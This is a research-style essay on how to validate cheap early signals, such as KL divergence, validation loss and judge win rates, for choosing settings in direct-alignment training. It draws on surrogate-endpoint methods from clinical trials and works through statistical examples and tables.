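Factual accuracy is also an incomplete measure of quality. Arena doesn't penalize responses that make no claims, so a model that refused every request would score well on accuracy despite being useless. This is why Arena's combined ranking gives human preference a weight of 75% by default.

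The Arena data compare finished models, so they don't show how accuracy changes when a developer adjusts $\beta$ or trains for longer. In direct alignment, though, Shi and colleagues found that chat quality and trivia answers were best at different levels of chosen likelihood, so the best checkpoint for general chat may not be the best one for facts.

A judge that disagrees with voters isn't always wrong about quality. In Han and Kim's study, the two larger Anthropic models agreed with voters less than the small Haiku model did. The researchers suggest that the larger models may have put more weight on correctness and less on presentation, but they didn't test this.

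### How many prompts does a win rate need?

With $n$ prompts and a true win rate near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. For the 433 prompts that Shi and colleagues used, this is 2.4 percentage points, for a 95% margin of error of 4.7 points. Their actual error was probably somewhat smaller, because they averaged win probabilities, which vary less than yes-or-no verdicts.

The difference between two checkpoints' win rates includes sampling error from both. If each checkpoint is tested on a separate set of 433 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points. Using the same prompts and competitor responses for both reduces this error, because a prompt that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the other. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' verdicts on the same prompt, the standard error becomes $\sqrt{0.5\,(1-\rho)/n}$, where $n$ is the number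 of prompts.

| Correlation $\rho$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference, 433 prompts | 3.4 points | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Prompts needed for a margin of error of 2 points | 4,800 | 2,400 | 960 |

Evaluating two models on the same prompts takes almost no extra work. If their per-prompt scores have a correlation of 0.8, this pairing estimates the difference in their win rates as precisely as an unpaired comparison with five times as many prompts. It doesn't reduce judge bias.

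### Picking the best of many checkpoints

A developer who measures many checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest win rate will partly be selecting for luck. Suppose all the checkpoints are equally good, and their errors are independent with a standard error of 2.4 points. The highest measured win rate will then exceed the true one by this much on average:

| Checkpoints tested | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
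|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 4.5 points | 5.4 points |

Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts makes their errors correlated, which reduces these figures. A correlation of 0.5 reduces them by about 30%.

Chance can also produce what looks like over-optimization. If five checkpoints are equally good, the highest measured win rate comes before the last checkpoint four times out of five, and the last checkpoint measures 2.8 points below the peak on average. A small decline in a single run is therefore weak evidence that quality has fallen.

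Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this error, but not the effect of selecting for the judge's biases. Suppose true quality and judge bias each vary between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2 points, sampling error has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and all three are independent and normally distributed. A checkpoint that scores 5 points above average would then be expected to score 2.9 points above average on new prompts with the same judge. Only half of that, about 1.5 points, would reflect better quality.

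A different judge would help if its biases were unrelated to the first judge's. In Han and Kim's data, three judges from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Each comparison had only one voter, so part of that overlap probably comes from unusual votes, and the 15.8% figure doesn't measure how many errors the judges share.

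### Does this undermine the evidence for over-optimization?

The main studies of over-optimization in direct alignment used automated judges as the ground truth for quality. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, Barla and colleagues used Llama-3-70B, and Shi and colleagues used a private reward model. In the original DPO paper, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. This supports using GPT-4 to judge ordinary summaries, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 and people would still agree about text from a model far past its peak quality.

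Judge error is unlikely to explain the largest declines. In Huang and colleagues' DPO runs at $\beta=0.05$, the win rate fell by about 18 points between the first and fourth epochs. If the true win rate had stayed the same, the judge would have had to become that much less likely to choose the model's responses. At $\beta=0.005$, the win rate ended at 0.5%, which no plausible bias could produce. A judge bias toward long responses would also tend to make a decline look smaller in models whose responses keep getting longer.

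The location of the peak is less certain. A growing bias in the model's favor would delay the measured peak, as in the invented run above, so quality could start to decline while the measured win rate is still rising. Small differences between losses or settings are uncertain for the same reason.

This bias is more likely to undermine claims that more training improved the responses than claims that it made them worse. Barla and colleagues found that higher validation losses generally went with better win rates, which is part of the case against stopping at the lowest loss. If the later checkpoints won more often mainly because they wrote in a style that Llama-3-70B favors, people might have seen less improvement, or none. Human ratings of a few checkpoints on either side of the validation-loss minimum would test this.

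## What evidence would validate a signal?

None of the direct alignment studies described so far estimated a trial-level association between an early signal and the quality of the finished model. According to *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, VanderWeele has argued that the medical method of comparing effects across completed trials may be the most promising of four approaches to evaluating surrogates. The same design would work for training runs, but it needs many of them, so it makes sense to begin with steps that take little compute.

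### Fix the decision and the outcome

Suppose a developer is choosing β and the learning rate for DPO. They train 12 settings on the first 10% of the data, finish training the three with the best signal values, and keep the one with the highest win rate. A validation study has to test how well the signal works for choosing which settings to finish, rather than for deciding when to stop a run.

Before training anything, researchers should write down the signal's formula, the held-out pairs, and the update at which they will read the signal. Ten signals read at five points give 50 candidates. In a study of 20 settings, the best of 50 independent, worthless candidates would correlate with quality at about 0.5 on average, purely by chance.

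Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) address this kind of cherry-picking in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. In their checklist, they ask trial teams to state which other surrogates they considered, why they chose theirs, and exactly which outcome it replaces. They criticize a sleep apnea protocol that names only "cardiovascular outcomes". "Response quality" is just as vague. A usable definition would be how often human raters prefer the final model's responses to the reference model's on a fixed list of 1,000 chat prompts.

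### Try to rule the signal out cheaply

If a signal is good enough to choose between settings, models with the same signal value should be about equally good, however they were trained. Researchers could test this for KL, for example, with a few runs that reach 10 nats by lowering β, raising the learning rate or training longer. They would use several seeds for each method and compare the win rates. Large differences between methods would mean that KL can't be used to choose between them, even with more data.

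*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) reports a similar test on a robot policy, a model that chooses a robot's movements. The test added noise to the policy's actions, either a little throughout the task or more at critical moments such as lining up a lid with a box. The policy's average error on recorded demonstrations rose by about 2.5% in both cases, but its success rate over 50 starting scenes fell by 4 percentage points with the spread-out noise and by 40 with the concentrated noise.

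A signal that passes such a test has survived only the few routes that the researchers tried, so it still needs the larger study.

### Choose the settings at random

The researchers next define the intervention class, for example DPO on one base model and one dataset, with β from 0.01 to 0.5 and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. They draw settings at random from these ranges, so any later setting drawn the same way comes from the same population. Settings that engineers picked by hand because they looked promising may not.

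A broad class of interventions can hide a surrogate's failure for some of its members. Schultzberg simulated a population in which one intervention in five followed a weaker relationship between surrogate and outcome. The estimated trial-level $R^2$ was close to the true value (0.34 against 0.33), but 26% of the changes released under the resulting rule were harmful, when the target was at most 10%. In medicine, *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Poad, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examined treatment classes separately because earlier research suggested that a surrogate might be valid for some and not for others.

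### Use separate seeds for signal and quality

Each setting needs several runs with different seeds, and the baseline needs more, because an error in the baseline shifts every estimated effect. Researchers read the signal at the preset early point in training and measure quality at the end.

If the signal and the quality are measured in the same run, a lucky seed can improve both and make the signal look more predictive than it is. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the two measurement errors raised the estimated $R^2$ from about 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the signal on some seeds and the quality on others. The signal runs can stop at 10% of the data, so they add little compute. A study of whether to continue a particular run should instead take both measurements from that run, because the effect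 of its seed is useful information for that decision.

Extra checkpoints can't replace extra runs. *Surrogate endpoint evaluation using data from one large global randomized controlled trial* split a single trial by country, site and region, and concluded that this can suggest candidate surrogates but that other trials must confirm them. Checkpoints from one run are even weaker evidence than these subgroups.

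The uncertainty estimates have to account for this grouping. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. They resampled whole training configurations, keeping all the seeds of each one together. This works well only with enough configurations. Their replication had 12 runs but only four configurations, which allow just 35 different resamples, so its intervals may be too narrow.

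### Correct for noise

Noise in the estimated effects can make a good signal look bad. A measurement's reliability is the share of the variance in its estimated effects that comes from true differences between interventions. If the errors in the signal and the outcome are unrelated, Schultzberg shows that

$$R^2_{\text{observed}}=\kappa_S\,\kappa_T\,R^2_{\text{true}},$$

where $\kappa_S$ and $\kappa_T$ are the reliabilities of the signal and the outcome.

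In Schultzberg's main example, the true effects have a variance of 4 on the signal and 0.09 on the outcome, with a covariance of 0.465. Measurement error adds 1 to the first variance and 0.09 to the second, so the reliabilities are 4/5 = 0.8 and 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Unrelated errors don't change the covariance, so

$$R^2_{\text{true}}=\frac{0.465^2}{4\times 0.09}=0.60,\qquad R^2_{\text{observed}}=\frac{0.465^2}{5\times 0.18}=0.24.$$

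The observed value is far below IQWiG's lower cutoff of 0.49. Researchers correct it by subtracting the error variances, which they can estimate from the number of prompts and the differences between seeds.

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for win rates. Suppose the true effects on win rate have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each evaluation uses 433 prompts. Ignoring differences between seeds, the reliability is 0.44 if each model gets different prompts, and 0.61 if the models share prompts and the verdicts on them have a correlation of 0.5.

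The correction removes most of the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise. With a true $R^2$ of 0.5, reliabilities of 0.5 and 200 simulated interventions, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one averaged 0.53. The corrected estimate had a typical error of 0.17, which rose to 0.28 when the variance of the measurement error was twice the true variance.

The correction can also give badly wrong estimates on old training logs. Developers tend to abandon runs that look bad early, so a log of finished runs contains mostly those that passed some informal screen. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true $R^2$ was 0.6 and the log included only interventions with above-average scores. The correction for noise subtracted more variation than the screen had left, and the estimate came out as 1. Researchers can adjust for the screen if they know exactly what it was, but otherwise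 they need new runs.

### How many interventions, and at what cost?

Schultzberg also simulated rules meant to keep harmful changes to at most 5% of releases. Each simulated study estimated its rule from 100, 200 or 400 past interventions, with a true $R^2$ of 0.6.

| Past interventions | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of releases, average over studies | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Studies whose rule exceeded 5% | 20% | 13% | 6% |

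On average, the harmful share stays within the set limit at every study size, but a developer has only one study to rely on. With 100 interventions, one simulated study in five produces a rule that exceeds this limit, and the harmful share reaches 16.8% in the worst simulated study. These simulations also assume that the statistical model is correct.

Testing this many settings takes a lot of compute. Suppose each setting gets three seeds trained on 10% of the data to measure the signal and three trained to the end to measure quality. Each setting then needs the equivalent of 3.3 full runs, so 100, 200 and 400 settings need about 330, 660 and 1,320 full runs, plus the baseline. The scaling-laws experiments, among the largest on over-optimization in direct alignment, had 63 runs.

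Training 12 settings briefly and finishing three takes as much compute as 3.9 full runs, so the developer in the example saves 8.1 of the 12 full runs on each decision. A study with 200 settings would therefore save as much compute as it used only after about 80 such decisions. Running the study on a model a tenth of the size would cut that to about eight, but only if the relationship carries over to the large model, which the Pythia results give reason to doubt.

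Validating a very strong signal might require far fewer settings, perhaps as few as the 25 trials in the simulations by Gillhaus and colleagues. A developer who only changes β and the learning rate may not need a signal, because a smooth curve fitted to the win rates of a few dozen finished runs could predict the best setting. A validation study makes most sense for a signal that many teams will reuse.

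### How strong does the relationship have to be?

The study should report $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ with its confidence interval, along with the surrogate threshold effect. The threshold is easier to act on, because it shows how often the signal would settle a decision. In Schultzberg's main example, with a 10% limit on the risk of a wrong decision, the results were:

| True $R^2$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
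| Surrogate gain needed to release a change | 4.8 points | 2.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Changes the rule can accept or reject without testing the outcome | 3% | 20% | 43% |

Even at an $R^2$ of 0.6, four changes in five need a direct test. A more precise signal helps somewhat, since halving its standard error at that $R^2$ lowers the threshold from 2.9 to 2.4 points. Doubling the standard error raises the threshold to 5.2 points.

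### Measure the quality of the choices

A correlation counts every ranking error, but some errors cost the developer nothing. Kim and colleagues use two measures that are closer to the decision. The top-k hit rate is the share of runs in which the best checkpoint is among the k that the signal ranks highest. Selection regret is the quality lost by following the signal:

$$\text{regret}=\max_i q_i-q_{\text{picked}},$$

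where $q_i$ is the quality of candidate $i$. They divide it by the gap between the best and worst candidates, so 0 is a perfect choice and 1 is the worst possible.

Here are two invented signals that rank four settings with win rates of 62% (A), 61% (B), 60% (C) and 45% (D):

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, best first | C, B, A, D | D, A, B, C |
| Regret if the developer takes the top setting | 2 points | 17 points |
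| Is the best setting in the top two? | no | yes |
| Regret if the developer finishes the top two and keeps the better one | 1 point | 0 points |

Signal 1 is much safer for a developer who takes the top setting without checking it, but Signal 2 is slightly better for one who finishes two runs and measures both. The study should therefore compute regret for the number of runs the developer will finish.

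Kim and colleagues applied these measures to validation loss in 8 simulated robot tasks, with 10 training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They computed the loss on recordings from two sources.

| | Random choice | Loss on expert demonstrations | Loss on recordings with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint ranked first | 8% | 31% | 0% |
| Best checkpoint in top three | 25% | 59% | 4% |
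| Best checkpoint in top five | 42% | 75% | 9% |
| Normalized regret | | 0.24 | 0.61 |

With the same checkpoints, changing only the recordings turned a useful signal into one that was worse than chance. Reward accuracy and validation loss in direct alignment also depend on a fixed dataset, so a study should compute them on held-out pairs from more than one source.

### Compare it with a rule that needs no signal

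A weakness of regret is that noise makes the best measured candidate look better than it is. Comparing the signal's choice with a simple fixed rule's choice on new prompts avoids this problem and also shows whether the signal is worth having.

Chang and colleagues made this comparison in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate good answers. They compared a fixed rule, keeping the last checkpoint, with choosing either the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the one whose own answers to validation questions were most often correct. The table gives the gain in test accuracy over the last checkpoint, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

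| | Math, 60 runs | Commonsense questions, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |

Selecting checkpoints by checking the model's own answers beat selecting them by validation loss, by 0.71 points in math and 1.05 on the commonsense questions. Neither experiment showed a clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint, so reporting only the comparison with validation loss would have made the method look useful. There was room for improvement, because the best and worst checkpoints in a typical run differed by 3.5 points.

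In direct alignment, the last checkpoint is often past peak quality, so it is too weak a baseline for testing a signal. A fairer baseline is to stop after a fixed share of the data, or to use the β and learning rate that worked best on the previous model. Researchers should choose that share using some of the runs and compare the signal with the baseline on the rest.

Chang and colleagues also fixed the protocol for the commonsense experiment before training and chose the checkpoints before looking at any test results. A study of direct alignment signals could easily do the same.

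### Test it on an unseen model family, dataset and loss

Leaving out one setting at a time tests the signal only within its intervention class. To test whether it works more widely, researchers should fit the relationship on some model families, datasets and losses, then predict the effects in others. In their companion checklist for reports of finished trials, Manyara and colleagues call for a similar test, using trials that appeared after the original analysis or whose data weren't available for it.

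The predictions have to be right in size as well as in order. Schultzberg suggests regressing the actual effects on the predicted ones and checking for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If a signal predicts gains of 2, 4 and 6 points and the real gains are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect but the slope is 0.5. A developer who used the old threshold on the new model would accept changes with too little evidence.

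One successful transfer to a new model family isn't enough to validate a signal, because a signal with no predictive value would still correlate positively with over-optimization about half the time. The chance of it doing so in all of five independent families is about 3%.

### What to report

Medical researchers often leave out details that readers need to judge a surrogate. *A Systematic Review and Recommendation for Reporting of Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (Xie, Halabi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 80 meta-analyses of cancer surrogates and found gaps in how these reported trial selection, endpoint definitions and main statistical results. Xie, Halabi and colleagues wrote a checklist called ReSEEM in response. Manyara and colleagues also cite an analysis of 109 trial reports with a surrogate as the main outcome, of which only 37 discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

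A report on a training signal would need to list every run, including those that crashed or researchers stopped early, and give the signal's exact formula. Manyara and colleagues also ask for the slope between the two effects with its confidence interval, the strength of the association and the prediction intervals. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026), which grades cancer surrogates, gives some idea of what matters most. It awards up to eight points for the trial-level association, four for the number of trials and two for the individual-level association.

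Under the medical checklists, trial teams should also comment on whether a trial designed around a surrogate is large and long enough to detect harms. For training runs, this means checking the finished models for rare failures, because a signal that predicts the average win rate may miss a rise in unsafe answers. Trial teams should also say how others can get their data. If researchers published the signals and final quality for every training run, several groups could together test the hundreds of settings that none could test alone.

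### Keep checking after adoption

Once a developer uses a signal to stop runs that look bad early, the evidence about that signal becomes one-sided, because nobody learns whether those runs would have turned out well. The companies Schultzberg describes have the opposite gap in their evidence, because they no longer run A/B tests on the changes that score best.

The relationship can also change after validation, for instance when engineers start to favor tricks that raise the signal. Schultzberg used the simulated bend described earlier to compare ways of detecting this. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests detected the bend in only 1.7% of simulations. Running A/B tests on a random 40% of the releases detected it in 96%, typically within 3.5 periods, or about 27 audited releases. This cut the number of harmful releases after the bend from 59 to 23.

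The developer with 12 settings could pick one of the nine rejected runs at random and train it to the end. This uses 0.9 of a full run's compute per decision, out of the 8.1 saved. To audit a stopping rule, the developer would sometimes keep training past the point where the signal triggers a stop. The choice has to be random, because engineers would otherwise finish the runs they already suspected were good, and those runs are weak evidence about the rest.

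### Combine several signals into an index

Several weak signals might work better together. The surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues proposed for experiments with slow outcomes, does this by predicting the outcome from all the early measurements at once. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, explain how it works. Researchers first use old data to estimate

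$$h(x,s)=\mathbb{E}[T\mid X=x,\,S=s],$$

where $T$ is the outcome, $S$ is the set of early signals and $X$ is what was known before treatment, such as the model's size. In the new experiment they average $h$ under each treatment, and the difference is the predicted effect.

The method depends on three conditions:

- Nothing outside $X$ influences both the choice of treatment and the results. Researchers can guarantee this for training runs by assigning settings at random.
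- Given $X$, the signals together meet Prentice's fourth criterion. Margueritte and colleagues consider this more plausible for a set of relevant signals than for one. But as the earlier four-response example showed, the index would need at least one signal based on the quality of fresh samples, such as an early win rate on a few hundred prompts.
- The link between signals and outcome is the same in the old and new data. This is the hardest to defend when the model family or loss changes.

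An index can also fit past results even when its signals have no predictive value. Regressing the results of 16 configurations on ten such signals gives an average $R^2$ of 0.67, compared with 0.05 for 200 configurations. Matching the average effect of a single intervention is even weaker evidence because, as Margueritte and colleagues point out, researchers can rescale almost any signal that the intervention changes until it matches. For example, if lowering β raises the margin by 2 and the win rate by 4 points, doubling the change in the margin gives the exact change in the win rate.

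### Use cheap signals without having to trust them

A signal doesn't have to be a valid surrogate to be useful. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, study how to combine a few true measurements with many cheap predictions. Suppose people compare a model's responses with a competitor's on $n$ randomly chosen prompts, while a model judge gives verdicts on those prompts and on $N$ others. A simple version of the estimate is

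$$\hat q=\bar H_{\text{rated}}-\lambda\big(\bar J_{\text{rated}}-\bar J_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average human verdict, $\bar J$ is the average judge verdict, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets.

For example, people prefer the model on 55% of the rated prompts. The judge prefers it on 60% of those prompts and 64% of the others, which suggests that the rated prompts were a little harder than average. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate becomes 57%. If the judge overrated the model by ten points on both sets of prompts, the estimate would be the same, because it depends only on the difference between the judge's two averages.

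The gain depends on the correlation between the judge's and the human verdicts on single prompts. With the best $\lambda$, 200 human verdicts and 2,000 extra judge verdicts are as precise as this many human verdicts alone:

| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent human verdicts | 200 | 218 | 297 | 478 |

A correlation of −0.6 helps as much as one of 0.6, because $\lambda$ can be negative. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ goes to zero in large samples and the judge does no harm, though estimating $\lambda$ from a few ratings adds some noise. Ji and colleagues improve on the simple version by using machine learning to predict the human verdict from the judge's verdict and other information. This helps when the judge's verdicts are crude or the judge suits a different population.

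The gain may be small in practice. If the correlation is about 0.22, the median agreement Han and Kim measured between model judges and individual voters, the effective number of human verdicts rises only from 200 to about 209. Averaging several people's verdicts on each prompt would probably raise the correlation, but it would cost more.

This method can make the final comparison between finished runs cheaper and the quality measurements in a validation study more reliable. It doesn't forecast anything, because it needs human ratings of the same model the developer wants to evaluate.
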